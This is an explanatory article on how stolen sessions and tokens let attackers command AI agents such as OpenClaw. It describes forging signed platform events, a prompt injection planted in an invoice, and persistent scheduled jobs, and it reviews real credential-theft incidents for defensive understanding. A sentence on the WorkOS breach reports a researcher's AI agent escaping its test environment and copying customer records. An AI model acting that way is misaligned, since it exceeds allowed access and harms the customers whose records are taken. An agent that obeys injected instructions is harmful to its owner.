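# Commands sent to AI agents through stolen chat sessions and tokens

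## How a chat message becomes an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can run commands, read files or send messages. Many people give their agents orders through messaging apps they already use, such as Telegram, Slack and WhatsApp, or through a chat page in a browser. The agent's software identifies the sender by a credential, which is secret data that a device or program presents on the person's behalf. The software cannot check who is typing, so anyone who copies the credential can send requests that the agent treats as coming from its owner, the person or team whose orders it should follow.

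OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, is a convenient example because its code and security documents are public. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it appeared in November 2025 under another name, became OpenClaw in January 2026, and connects a model to more than fifteen outside services. Several Chinese companies have built products on it. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these products, including ones from Tencent and Moonshot AI.

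### From the phone to the tool call

Suppose the owner picks up her phone and types "summarise this week's invoices" to her agent in Slack.

The Slack app holds a session token, a secret (in a browser, often a cookie) that keeps a person logged in after sign-in, so it does not ask for her password. Slack checks that the token belongs to a live session and treats whoever holds the phone as the person who logged in. It then attaches her account's identifier to the message.

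Most session tokens are bearer tokens. Under the standard definition, given in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), anyone who holds a bearer token can use it in every way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key.

The message next goes to the gateway, the program that receives messages from chat apps and passes them to the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single gateway holds all the chat connections on a machine. It has an adapter for each platform, which either checks the platform for new messages or waits for the platform to send them. To act on a platform, the gateway usually needs a bot token, the credential that lets a program act as a bot account, such as one that posts weather forecasts in a Telegram group. For WhatsApp, OpenClaw's gateway instead opens its own session and stores the credentials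 in a file.

Where the platform pushes messages, the gateway has to rule out forgeries sent by someone else to the same web address. Slack and the receiving program therefore share a key, the signing secret. A company's expenses app, for instance, can use its signing secret to confirm that a "new claim" command really came from Slack. Slack documents the calculation:

signature = "v0=" + HMAC-SHA256(signing secret, "v0:" + timestamp + ":" + message body)

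HMAC-SHA256 is a keyed hash, a short fingerprint that only a holder of the key can compute. The receiving program repeats the calculation on the message as it arrived and compares the results. It also discards any message whose timestamp differs from its own clock by more than five minutes. This limits replay, in which someone resends a copied message as if it were new, but a copy resent within the five minutes would still pass unless the program also records which events it has handled. A correct signature shows that the event came from Slack unaltered, but not who was using the phone.

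The next check is the allowlist, the list of accounts whose messages the agent will act on. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes the default procedure for adding accounts, called pairing. An unknown sender receives a code, and the gateway ignores that sender's messages until the owner approves the code. Codes expire after an hour, and each channel can have at most three pending requests. Once a sender is on the list, the gateway only compares identifiers, so messages pass even if someone else has taken over the account since the owner approved it, perhaps months earlier. The allowlist controls only who can trigger the agent. A separate setting controls which surrounding text (quoted replies, thread history) reaches the model, and by default all of it does.

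The gateway then uses a session key to choose which conversation the message belongs to. A session key is easy to confuse with a session token, but it is only a label for sorting messages. OpenClaw's security guidance describes session identifiers as "routing selectors, not authorization tokens". By default, direct messages from every app go into one continuing conversation, so a request that arrives through Slack can draw on what the owner told the agent through Telegram.

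She could also have skipped Slack and used OpenClaw's own Mac app or web page, which connect straight to the gateway. Those clients present a gateway token, the credential for direct connections. A laptop app that controls an agent on a home server would hold one. A client also presents a device identity and signs a nonce, a value that works only once, so a recording of an earlier connection can't be reused. The owner must approve new devices, though the rules are looser for programs on the same machine. But the gateway token is still a shared bearer token, and the gateway authenticates the connection, not each message.

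Some products let users reach the agent through a company's website. Moonshot AI's KimiClaw, for example, relays chats from the Kimi website to an OpenClaw gateway, and Wang and colleagues describe a terminal and a file browser on the same site. The website login session has the same role here as the Slack account in the invoice example.

The request then reaches the model. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the steps in order: intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, reply and storage. The context contains the owner's request as text, alongside standing instructions and earlier conversation, and no step checks the sender again. The request is also vague. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts such instructions with a button click, which leaves a clear record of what the person agreed to. "Summarise this week's invoices"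 does not specify a mailbox or a folder, or whether the agent may open attachments, so the model's output has to determine these details.

That output contains a tool call, a structured request for a tool to act. In this case, the call might search the owner's mail for invoices. Software around the model checks the call against its rules on permitted tools, and can hold a shell command until someone approves it. By default, OpenClaw runs commands for a single trusted owner on the host computer without asking, and its guidance defends this as intentional. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that, even where rules apply, the policy check receives a legitimate tool call but no information about the intent behind it.

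The mail service also requires a credential. The agent presents an access token, a short-lived credential for making requests, like the one a calendar app uses to read someone's appointments. The app uses a second, longer-lived credential, called a refresh token, to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, so it still works next month without another login. In Jones and Hardt's sample reply, the access token lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token. NIST's *Session Management*, a chapter of the US standards agency's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), forbids services from treating an access token alone as a sign that the person is present, because both kinds of token can remain valid long after the person has left. Given a valid access token, the mail service returns the invoices, the model summarizes them, and the gateway posts the summary to Slack under the bot's name.

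### Why a stolen session gets past the login

The user proved her identity only once, when she signed in to Slack, before this chain of events began. Passwords, two-factor codes and passkeys (private keys that a device uses to answer a challenge from the genuine site) are used only at sign-in. The service then creates a random session secret and sends it to the browser or app, which includes it in later requests as the only proof of identity. If a thief's computer sends the same secret, the service responds in the same way and does not request the passkey, because it treats the login as already complete.

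NIST describes cookies as short-term secrets for the length of a session and says they "are not authenticators". Losing one still has much the same effect as losing the login. NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, an older page of guidance, calls a hijacked session "as damaging as an authentication failure", and the *Session Management Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers, warns that the attacker can fully impersonate the victim.

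NIST requires sessions to have an overall time limit and an inactivity limit. A thief's requests reset the inactivity limit, so the thief can keep a session alive until the overall limit runs out. But the thief may need only a few minutes if the session controls an agent. OpenClaw, for example, has a tool that creates scheduled jobs, which keep running after the chat that created them ends.

A bot authenticates with its token alone, without a login or second factor. Telegram tells developers that everyone who has the token "will have full control over your bot".

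Thieves usually get these credentials in one of four ways. An infostealer, malware that copies passwords, cookies, tokens and files from a computer, can take the browser's sessions and OpenClaw's credential files at once. A phishing page can pass the victim's password and login code to the real site and keep the session token that the site returns. A passkey generally prevents this, because the browser will not use it on the wrong site. Developers also leave secrets in code and logs. GitGuardian's *Telegram Bot Token* reports 522 occurrences of such tokens per million code commits, though some may no longer be valid, and Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw wrote Telegram bot tokens into its debugging logs. Finally, a software flaw can expose a token. Early versions of OpenClaw let a tool call choose the address to which the gateway client would connect, and the client sent its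 token there.

### Three attacks that look alike

To an owner who finds that the agent has forwarded her invoices to a stranger, several quite different attacks would look the same.

If someone stole her credential, every record along the path is accurate except for the human being at the start of it. The message came from her account, Slack signed it, and her identifier matched the allowlist. A Slack user token, which lets an app act for a particular person, has the same effect: Slack "treats the action as if that person performed it", in the words of Ussery (2026), in *Bot and user tokens explained*. The platform is in effect vouching for the thief. Tightening the allowlist will not help, because the allowlist made no mistake. The owner has to make the credential stop working. (A thief with the *bot's* token is in another position, appearing as the agent's account and not as the owner's.)

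Spoofing exploits a fault in how an agent checks who sent a message. Nextcloud Talk, a chat app that organisations run on their own servers, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change. OpenClaw's adapter used to accept a message if either one matched its allowlist. If the owner had put "alice" on the allowlist, any user who took the display name "alice" could command the agent without access to Alice's account. The developers fixed this by removing the comparison with display names. Suwansathit and colleagues count thirteen security advisories with the same root cause across OpenClaw's adapters for Telegram, Google Chat, Discord and others. Fixing the check prevents spoofing completely, but it does not stop an attacker who is logged in as Alice.

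Prompt injection doesn't require an account, because the attacker writes instructions into something the agent will read. For example, one of this week's invoices might contain an instruction to forward the others to an outside address. The owner sent the request herself and nobody has stolen anything, but the attacker's words end up in the same context as hers. OpenClaw's guidance warns that this can happen even when only the owner can message the agent. The guidance uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any message crafted to manipulate the model, including one from an allowed sender. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes people the agent accepts as senders from everyone else.

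Injected text that triggered the OpenClaw flaw described above would have sent the gateway token to the attacker, who would then have had a valid credential and no longer needed injection.

### The confused deputy

Writers on agent security often use an idea from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy had worked at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, kept statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the request, and the billing records were lost.

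Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use. The staff first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they had permission to use that file.

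Prompt injection fits this story well. Whoever wrote the poisoned invoice has no right to the owner's mail, but the agent does, and it uses that right on the writer's behalf. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) connects the story to AI agents and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

A command sent with a stolen credential only partly fits Hardy's confused deputy problem. Hardy's compiler could not specify whose authority it was using for each action. Even if an agent could, it would name the owner's authority and every check would pass, because the command arrived under a valid credential from the right account. The theft happened earlier, outside anything the agent can inspect, and capabilities would not reveal it.

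A thief who has only the owner's Slack session can read and write whatever she can in Slack, but can't reach the invoices in her mailbox and on her computer. The agent can reach them, and the thief can direct it with a Slack message. In OpenClaw, any allowed sender can trigger any tool call that the agent's policy permits, so the stolen session lets the thief use all of those tools. The damage would be smaller if Slack messages could only make the agent read the invoice folder. The thief could then get the invoices but couldn't use the agent for anything else.

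## What the holder of each stolen credential can do

A Slack session is one of the credentials on the path from the owner's phone to the tool call. Some of the others give a thief more power over the agent, and some give none. The table compares seven of these credentials, mostly using developer documentation from OpenClaw and the chat platforms. Documentation can't show how a particular company has set up its agent or whether a bug lets someone bypass the checks, so the table assumes ordinary settings and working checks.

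| Stolen credential | Whom the thief can act as | Does the agent treat his request as its owner's? | What he can read | What he cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's chat session | That person, in the chat app | Yes, if she is the owner. If she is only an allowed sender, the agent still obeys, sometimes with fewer tools | Her chats, and whatever the agent's tools can fetch | Use tools that the agent's policy denies her |
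| The agent's bot token | The agent's bot account | Usually not | Messages that the platform makes available to the bot | Write to the agent as its owner, apart from the exceptions below |
| Slack signing secret | Slack, when it delivers events to the agent | Yes, if the forged event carries the owner's identifier | Nothing directly | Log in to Slack, or read and post messages there |
| Gateway token | An operator of the gateway | Yes | Conversation histories, and whatever the tools can fetch | Reach a gateway that accepts connections only from its own machine |
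| Paired device's private key | That device | Yes, if the owner approved the device to control the agent | Whatever the device's permissions cover | Get wider permissions without a new approval |
| Web session at an AI provider | The account holder, on the provider's site | Yes | Saved chats, and data from services connected to the account | Reach services that she has not connected |
| OAuth token for a connected service | The agent or its owner, at that service | The request never reaches the agent | Data at that service, within the token's permissions | Command the agent, or use unrelated services |

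### Speaking as the bot and speaking as the owner

A thief who finds the Telegram bot token of an agent that handles its owner's invoices controls only the account through which the agent talks. He can send the owner a message that appears to come from her agent, perhaps asking her to retype a password, and she will have no easy way to tell that it is false. He can't send the agent a message that appears to come from her, because Telegram labels everything he sends with the bot's identifier. The agent would probably not respond to a message with that label, because OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* refers to filters for messages from the agent's own account.

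With the owner's session, the thief has the opposite position. He writes to the agent under her identifier, and the agent answers him.

The messages a thief can read with a stolen bot token depend on the platform. On Telegram, a bot receives every message in its private chats. In groups, privacy mode normally limits it to commands and replies meant for it, unless the bot is an administrator or its developer has turned the mode off. Telegram keeps undelivered messages for up to 24 hours, so the thief mostly sees new messages. The thief could also use the token to divert messages to himself, and the owner might notice only that her agent had stopped answering.

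A Slack bot token can also read past messages if the app has permission to read channel history. According to Slack's *Tokens*, the token belongs to the app rather than to a member, so it keeps working after the company deactivates the account of the person who installed the app. Older custom integrations use tokens that look like app credentials but act with the full powers of the person who created them, though Slack no longer recommends these tokens. If the owner made one years ago for a calendar script, a thief who finds it in the script could probably write to the agent as her.

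A Microsoft Teams bot exchanges an app ID and password for access tokens. Anyone who has a token can act for the bot until it expires, which takes an hour in an example from Microsoft. A thief with the password can keep obtaining new tokens. Teams bots ordinarily receive only the channel messages that mention them, but Microsoft's *Receive all messages for bots and agents* describes a permission that gives a bot every message in a channel or chat if the conversation's owner consents. OpenClaw's *Microsoft Teams manifest and permissions* includes this permission for channels. It also lets the app fetch messages through Microsoft's data interface, so a thief with the password might be able to read conversations not meant for the agent.

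A Discord bot token gives similar control over the bot's account. For WhatsApp, OpenClaw uses a session file instead of a bot token, and a thief who copies the file can send messages as the connected account. If the owner connected her own number, the thief can message her contacts as her.

### Forging a message from the platform

A thief who can imitate the chat platform has another way to reach the agent. He could send a forged message to the agent's web address with the owner's identifier and the words "send me the invoices". The agent will act on the message if it accepts it as coming from the platform. Whether a stolen secret lets him do this depends on how the platform authenticates its messages.

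| Platform and delivery method | How the receiving program checks the sender | Can a thief forge events with the program's copy of the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, over the web | A signature made with a shared signing secret | Yes |
| Telegram, over the web | An optional fixed secret sent with every delivery | Yes |
| Discord, over the web | A signature that the program checks with a public key | No |
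| Teams bot | A signed token that the program checks with Microsoft's public keys | No, unless the bot also accepts deliveries from Microsoft's test program |
| Teams outgoing webhook | A signature made with a shared key | Yes |

Slack and the receiving program use the same signing secret to sign and check messages, so a thief who has it can forge a message from the owner. The five-minute limit on timestamps doesn't prevent this, because the thief can sign a new message with the current time. The thief also needs the agent's web address and the owner's Slack identifier. The agent would normally reply in Slack, where the owner might see a reply to something she never wrote, but the forged message could ask the agent to send the result somewhere else.

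Slack also supports mutual TLS, in which the receiving server checks Slack's certificate when the connection opens. A stolen signing secret isn't enough to pass that check. Other Slack apps use Socket Mode, in which the app opens the connection to Slack and so needs no public address for deliveries. Those apps depend on another credential, the app-level token, which doesn't expire by default. A thief with that token could try to open his own connection and receive events meant for the agent.

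Discord signs its web deliveries with a private key. The app has only the matching public key, which can only check signatures, so stealing it achieves nothing. Discord also sends deliberately invalid signatures to each app's address from time to time, and removes the address if the app accepts them. By default, though, Discord apps receive events over a connection they open themselves, and OpenClaw has no code for receiving Discord web deliveries.

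For bots, Teams works on the same principle as Discord. Microsoft signs a token for each delivery, and the bot checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token names it as the recipient. The exception is the Bot Framework Emulator, a desktop program for testing bots. The Emulator can't sign as Microsoft, so it gets a token with the bot's own ID and password, and a developer who uses it must make the bot accept such tokens. If a live agent still accepts them, anyone who steals the bot's password can send it messages that claim to be from the owner. A copied access token for sending messages shouldn't work for this, because it names Microsoft's service as the recipient, not the bot.

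Teams also has a simpler feature, the outgoing webhook, which sends messages from a team's channels to an outside program. Like Slack, it uses a shared key, which never expires, according to Microsoft's *Create Outgoing Webhooks*.

Telegram's method is the weakest of these. Developers setting up web deliveries can choose a secret of up to 256 characters, which Telegram includes in each delivery. The secret stays the same whatever the message contains, so anyone who sees one delivery can copy the secret into a forged one. Telegram's *Bots FAQ* recommends an older alternative, putting a secret such as the bot token in the web address, on the grounds that nobody else knows it. But no secret in the address can keep out a thief who has stolen the bot token, because Telegram gives the bot's full delivery address to anyone who presents the token.

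An exception to the rule about bot tokens is that a thief with the token can forge orders from the owner if a Telegram agent relies only on its address being secret, because Telegram returns that address to anyone who holds the token. The agent can prevent this by using the separate delivery secret, which Telegram does not return with the address, or by collecting its messages from Telegram so that it needs no public address.

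### When other bots can give orders

Some owners want their agents to obey other bots. A monitoring bot might post "disk full on server 3" in a Slack channel, and the agent would clear some space. Anyone who steals the monitoring bot's token can then send the agent commands. The token may also be easier to steal than the owner's session, since someone probably wrote it into a configuration file and forgot about it.

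OpenClaw accepts messages from other bots by default on Slack, Discord and Mattermost (an open-source chat platform) if they meet its usual rules on mentions and permitted senders. An administrator can turn this off. On Telegram, OpenClaw has no separate setting for bots and applies the same allowlist to bots and people. OpenClaw limits exchanges between bots only to stop endless loops. Two bots can exchange 20 messages in 60 seconds before it blocks them for a minute, so a thief who needs one message would never reach the limit. Even if the agent will not take orders from a bot, the bot's messages can remain in the conversation the model reads, so the thief could still attempt a prompt injection.

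Telegram used to rule out this arrangement. Its *Bots FAQ* still says that bots can't see messages from other bots, to avoid loops, but an update that The Tech Outlook (2026) dates to May 2026 changed that. Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication* gives the new conditions. For private messages, both bots must have the feature turned on. In a group, only one of them needs it on if the message is a reply to the receiving bot or contains a command addressed to it. A bot with the feature on can also see all other bots' messages in a group if it is an administrator or has privacy mode off. An owner who relied on the old rule should check whether her allowlist includes any bots, and who holds their tokens.

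Another Telegram feature, Secretary Mode, lets a user connect a bot to her account to answer private messages for her. If she allows it to reply, the bot can write on her behalf in private chats that have received a message in the last 24 hours. A thief with the bot's token can do the same. The bot can also write to other bots in the chats it has access to, and one of those might be her agent. An agent that checked only which account a message came from could then mistake a thief who had stolen only the bot token for its owner.

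### Credentials that bypass the chat app

A web session at an AI provider is like a person's chat session, except that it reaches the agent directly, without a bot or an allowlist in between. In an ordinary one-to-one chat, the agent acts as the user, according to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026). If she has connected her mail and documents to her account, a thief with her session can ask the agent to search them, and the saved chats may show him what to ask for. The session can give him even more access where the provider also hosts the agent's computer. On the Kimi website, for instance, he would get the terminal and file browser that Wang and colleagues describe.

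A thief who copies an agent's OAuth token for a connected service, such as mail, can present it to that service without going through the agent. The agent's tool policy then doesn't apply, and no model can refuse the request. His access is narrower, however. An access token on Microsoft's identity platform is for a particular API, which has to validate it, so a token for reading mail should not open a code repository. He also can't command the agent directly, although a token that can edit documents or send mail would let him put instructions where the agent might read them.

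### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* shows how these powers combine in one product. It draws a single trust boundary around each gateway, which should serve either one person or a team whose members trust each other. People who don't trust each other should have separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or under separate operating system accounts. OpenClaw can give teammates different roles, but it describes these as guardrails for working together, not as isolation between hostile users.

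Anyone who authenticates to the gateway counts as a trusted operator, including a thief with the shared gateway token. OpenClaw divides operator permissions into eight scopes, including separate ones for reading, writing and administration, and a program can request only those it needs. But the web endpoints for chatting with the agent, invoking tools and reading conversation histories ignore such a request when the caller uses the shared token and, according to OpenClaw, restore the full default set of scopes. If the owner puts the token in a small dashboard that displays old conversations, a thief who copies it from there can also run tools.

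A gateway normally listens only on its own machine, so to use the token the thief needs malware there or a gateway that the owner has opened to the network. If he uses the gateway's main connection remotely, his computer would also show up as a new device awaiting the owner's approval.

A thief with a paired device's private key doesn't need a new pairing approval, because the gateway identifies him as a device the owner has already approved. The nonce doesn't stop him either, because he can sign each new one. He gets the scopes the owner approved for that device, and OpenClaw requires a new approval for anything broader. The key alone may not be enough, because the connection request in OpenClaw's documentation contains a token as well as the signature. Malware that copies files from the device could well take both the key and the token.

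The thief's access also depends on the kind of device he imitates. An *operator* device, such as the owner's laptop, gives the agent orders. A *node*, such as a phone that takes photos or a Mac that runs commands, carries out the agent's requests. With a node's key, the thief would receive those requests and could return false results, but he couldn't use the node's role to command the agent.

A session key only sorts messages, so a thief who learns one gains nothing unless he can also authenticate. Session keys also don't stop a thief who already has access from reading other people's conversations. By default, any agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) can list, read and search every session on the gateway. If five colleagues share a gateway, a thief with one colleague's Slack session may be able to ask the agent what the other four have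 told it.

The thief may also be able to ask for shell commands, since OpenClaw runs them without an approval prompt unless the owner turns prompts on. Prompts would help against a thief who has only the owner's Slack session, if they go somewhere other than Slack. They would probably not help against a thief who has the gateway token, because one of its eight scopes covers approvals, so he might be able to approve his own command.

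According to OpenClaw's *Security*, senders other than the owner, even those on the allowlist, can never use the agent's tools for scheduling jobs and controlling the gateway. A thief with the owner's session can therefore use the scheduling tool to set up a job that keeps running after the company closes the session, but a thief with a colleague's session can't. Both can use any other tools the agent's policy allows.

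OpenClaw's developers attribute most failures to cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They consider signatures on every message unnecessary once a connection is authenticated.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

How much a stolen chat session exposes also depends on whose permissions the agent uses at connected services. Some agents use the sender's permissions. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, works with the files and mail that the signed-in user can open. Slack's GitHub integration uses each member's GitHub token, so two people who type the same command can get different results.

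Anthropic released Claude Tag for Slack in June 2026. In shared channels, members give Claude a task by mentioning it in a message, and Claude acts under its own identity. According to Tenable, a security company that discussed the design with Anthropic, an administrator puts credentials for outside services into an "access bundle" and attaches it to a workspace or to particular channels. Everyone who can direct Claude in a channel then uses the same bundle. For GitHub, the bundle covers the code repositories that the organisation has chosen. For services such as Google Drive, it reuses the login of the administrator who connected them. Direct messages to Claude instead use the sender's own Claude account and connections.

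For example, a thief might steal the chat session of a junior accounts clerk who can open the invoice folder and her own mailbox but not the payroll folder.

If the agent uses the sender's permissions, the thief can get the invoices and the clerk's mail. He can't get payroll, because the file service refuses the agent just as it would refuse her. But the agent's search could find files she didn't know she could open, such as a salary spreadsheet that a manager once shared with the whole company by mistake.

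Suppose the clerk belongs to a finance channel where Claude has a shared bundle, and the administrator who connected Google Drive can open every folder. Unless the administrator has restricted the connection, the thief can ask Claude for the payroll folder and get it, even though the clerk's own account can't open it. He can't reach her mailbox through the channel, but if her Claude account is connected, he may be able to get her mail by sending Claude a direct message from her Slack account.

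The thief might also be able to leave the finance channel. In most Slack workspaces anyone can join a public channel, and Anthropic warns in documentation quoted by Tenable that in such cases "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control". He could join other public channels as the clerk and use whatever bundles he finds there. Anthropic advises administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels. Organisations can also require members to log in to Claude and have a suitable role before they can direct it, and Claude treats messages from anyone else as untrusted. This would stop the thief if the clerk has no such role, but it may not if she has one and has already logged in.

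On a shared OpenClaw gateway, the same thief could use every tool the policy allows an ordinary sender. By default, these can include shell commands on the host, so he might be able to read the payroll files if they are stored there, along with any credentials the agent's operating-system account can open.

If the victim is instead the finance director, an agent that uses the sender's permissions would give the thief everything the director can open, including payroll. Claude in the finance channel would give him the same access he had through the clerk's account. A company that uses the sender's permissions is therefore most at risk when a senior person's session is stolen, while one that uses a shared bundle has to protect every member of the channel equally well. An advantage of the shared design is that Claude can write only where the administrator has allowed it to, so a thief can't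 use the channel to change the director's private files. But GitHub attributes changes Claude makes there to the Claude app, so an investigator would need the Slack conversation to find out whose account requested them.

Tenable recommends individual permissions where the work allows it, and small bundles where it doesn't. In June 2026, Anthropic announced plans to add checks on the individual user on top of the channel's permissions, which would keep whoever stole the clerk's credential out of payroll. It also planned to let users approve single sensitive actions as they come up. This would stop a thief with a stolen session only if the approval request went to a device or account that the thief didn't control.

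## Reported thefts of AI sessions and tokens

In most published cases, thieves who stole AI credentials used them to run AI models at the victim's expense or to copy data from services connected to an agent, rather than to control the agent itself. These cases still matter to agent owners because the thieves could often have used the same sessions and tokens to give an agent orders.

### Claude login sessions, August 2026

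In late August 2026, Anthropic emailed some users of Claude, its AI assistant, to warn them that someone had been using their accounts. The thief had copies of their session cookies and so didn't need a password or a second factor, as Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* notes.

Infostealers had copied the cookies from the victims' computers. Anthropic named six malware families: Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. Kovacs writes in *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* that they usually arrive in unofficial downloads or malicious apps. None of them targets Claude in particular. Anthropic believes that a thief began picking Claude sessions out of data the malware had already collected, so whoever used a session may not have infected the computer.

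The thief used up the victims' paid allowance. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026) explains how the loss could be greater. Subscribers can buy usage credits to keep working past their plan's limit at developer rates. They can also turn on auto-reload, which buys more credits whenever the balance runs low. If a subscriber has turned on both, a thief can use up the allowance and the credits, then trigger automatic purchases up to whatever monthly limit the subscriber has set.

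Thieves also resell stolen accounts. Engadget cites Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, who described a trade in hijacked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. It also cites research by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, on "transfer stations", which pool stolen credentials and sell access to AI services for much less than the retail price. Unit 42 attributes the trade to the scarcity and high price of AI computing power, which make it possible to profit quickly from stolen access. The person using a stolen session may therefore be a customer who wants cheap answers and does not care whose account it is.

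Anthropic says its own systems detected the activity. Users who checked could also have seen their usage limits seem to refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude. This would have been harder to notice for someone who used Claude heavily all day.

Anthropic signed out the affected sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. Signing out stops a copied cookie from working, but malware still on the computer can copy the new cookie as soon as the user logs in again. Anthropic told users to remove the malware first, then secure the email account they use for Claude, and only then add a card again. It also warned that it might sign them out again if it saw more misuse.

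The reports don't give the number of victims or the amount of money involved. According to Malwarebytes, nobody knows how the criminals spread the malware or whether they were targeting people who use Claude for work. It is unclear whether the thief read any saved chats or used the mail and documents that some victims may have connected to their accounts. Anthropic's email describes only the use of the victims' allowance, though the stolen sessions would have let the thief do more. Engadget asked Anthropic for comment and got no reply.

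Thieves have stolen login tokens from OpenAI users as well as Claude users. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the identity company Okta, reports 2,937 encrypted login tokens in a set of infostealer data released on 2 August 2026. OpenAI had set most of them. A thief cannot read an encrypted token but may still be able to replay it. Of all the login tokens in the data, encrypted or not, 1,843 had not expired when it was released. Some of the tokens may never have been used by anyone but their owners.

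### An OpenClaw agent's files, February 2026

The security company Hudson Rock reported in February 2026 that an infostealer had taken the configuration files of a user's OpenClaw agent. One file held the gateway token, the owner's email address and the location of the agent's workspace. Another held the private key of a paired device. The malware also took the agent's memory files and a file called soul.md, which contained its standing instructions, including one to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. Hudson Rock infers that the memory files probably contained private messages, calendar events and a daily log of the owner's activities.

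Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, one of the families in the Claude case. It collected files with certain extensions and folders with certain names, including the agent's folder, but had no component made for OpenClaw. A thief can therefore steal these credentials without knowing about OpenClaw. Hudson Rock expects malware developers to add components that decode agent files like these, as they already have for Chrome and Telegram.

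Hudson Rock showed that the files were stolen. Its report describes what a thief could do with them, but gives no sign that anyone connected to the gateway or sent the agent a message.

Someone could have done so only if the gateway accepted connections from outside its own machine. Hudson Rock itself says that the gateway token works remotely only "if the port is exposed". The gateway doesn't accept outside connections by default, but many owners have changed this. The Hacker News cites an analysis by the security company SecurityScorecard that found hundreds of thousands of exposed OpenClaw instances.

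If this victim's gateway was one of them, the thief had an unusually complete set of credentials. The private key could have let him skip the approval that a new device needs, and he would have learned from the memory files what was worth asking for. Hudson Rock also says the key might open encrypted logs or paired cloud services, but that would depend on the owner's setup, which the report doesn't describe in enough detail to judge.

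Hudson Rock found the theft by tracking infostealer infections, not by noticing odd behavior from the agent. Neither its report nor The Hacker News's says whether the owner found out or replaced the token and the key. Around the same time, OpenClaw's maintainers announced plans for a check for unsafe settings, which might find an exposed gateway but would not detect a copied token.

### Drift's tokens, August 2025

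Drift, a marketing chat agent from the software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at other services. In August 2025 a thief stole those tokens and replayed them against Salesforce, Google Workspace and many other applications, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025).

The intruder took the tokens from Salesloft, the supplier of Drift, rather than from each customer's computers. According to Workday, a business software company that used Drift, Salesloft confirmed on 26 August that its systems had been compromised. A blog post, *How 700 Enterprises Got Breached Through Apps Their Teams Forgot They Authorized* (2026), reports that this one break-in gave access to more than 700 companies over ten days, including Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, and attributes the theft to a group that investigators call UNC6395. Multi-factor authentication didn't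 block the stolen refresh tokens, because each customer had already completed the login when it connected Drift.

The thief copied a great deal of data. Workday learned of the problem on 23 August, three days before Salesloft confirmed it. Workday disconnected Drift, invalidated Drift's tokens and began removing related integrations. It also checked which of its suppliers used Drift, since a token stolen from a supplier could expose Workday's data. Okta saw attempts to use stolen tokens against its systems and says its defences blocked them.

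In the invoice example, the thief has the credential the owner uses to command her agent. The Drift thief instead had the credentials the agent used to reach other services, and he presented them to those services himself. Drift's model never received a request, so only the permissions on each token and the checks at the receiving service could limit what he did. A count of affected organisations doesn't show how much each one lost, and Okta and Workday don't report anyone giving Drift itself an order.

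Something similar happened in 2026 at Context.ai, whose office suite lets people build documents and spreadsheets with AI agents. In its *Security Update* (2026), dated 19 April, the company said a recent incident might have affected some consumer users, but not current enterprise installations. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the attack from a Lumma infection at Context.ai to a public disclosure by the web hosting company Vercel about two months later. At least one customer's report suggests that leaked credentials were triggering warnings nine days before Vercel's announcement. Trend Micro says such attacks are hard to spot because the intruder uses permissions the application already has, which rarely sets off standard alarms.

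### The breaches of autumn 2026

Between 30 October and 2 November 2026, three companies that serve software developers disclosed breaches. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported them together as part of a rise in AI token theft and AI-assisted attacks. The companies' own statements show that the breaches have less in common than this suggests.

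According to *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) by WorkOS, which sells login software, a security researcher's AI agent escaped from its test environment, used a predictable credential to get into an internal tool, and copied customer records. Nobody had stolen AI tokens from WorkOS or stolen a session to command the agent.

Northflank and Trigger.dev both run other companies' programs, and at each company an attacker reached environment variables, the settings and secrets that a hosting platform passes to a program when it starts. Northflank told customers on 30 October to assume that the attacker had decrypted all their variables and to replace every key. It later said that users had reported unauthorised use of their AI API keys, which let a program send requests to a model and charge them to the account holder. It hasn't explained how the attacker got in or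 how many customers lost secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). At Trigger.dev, the attacker read the variables of some organisations. The company blocked the exploit and emailed the account owners, according to *Security Disclosure* by its technology chief, Allam (2026).

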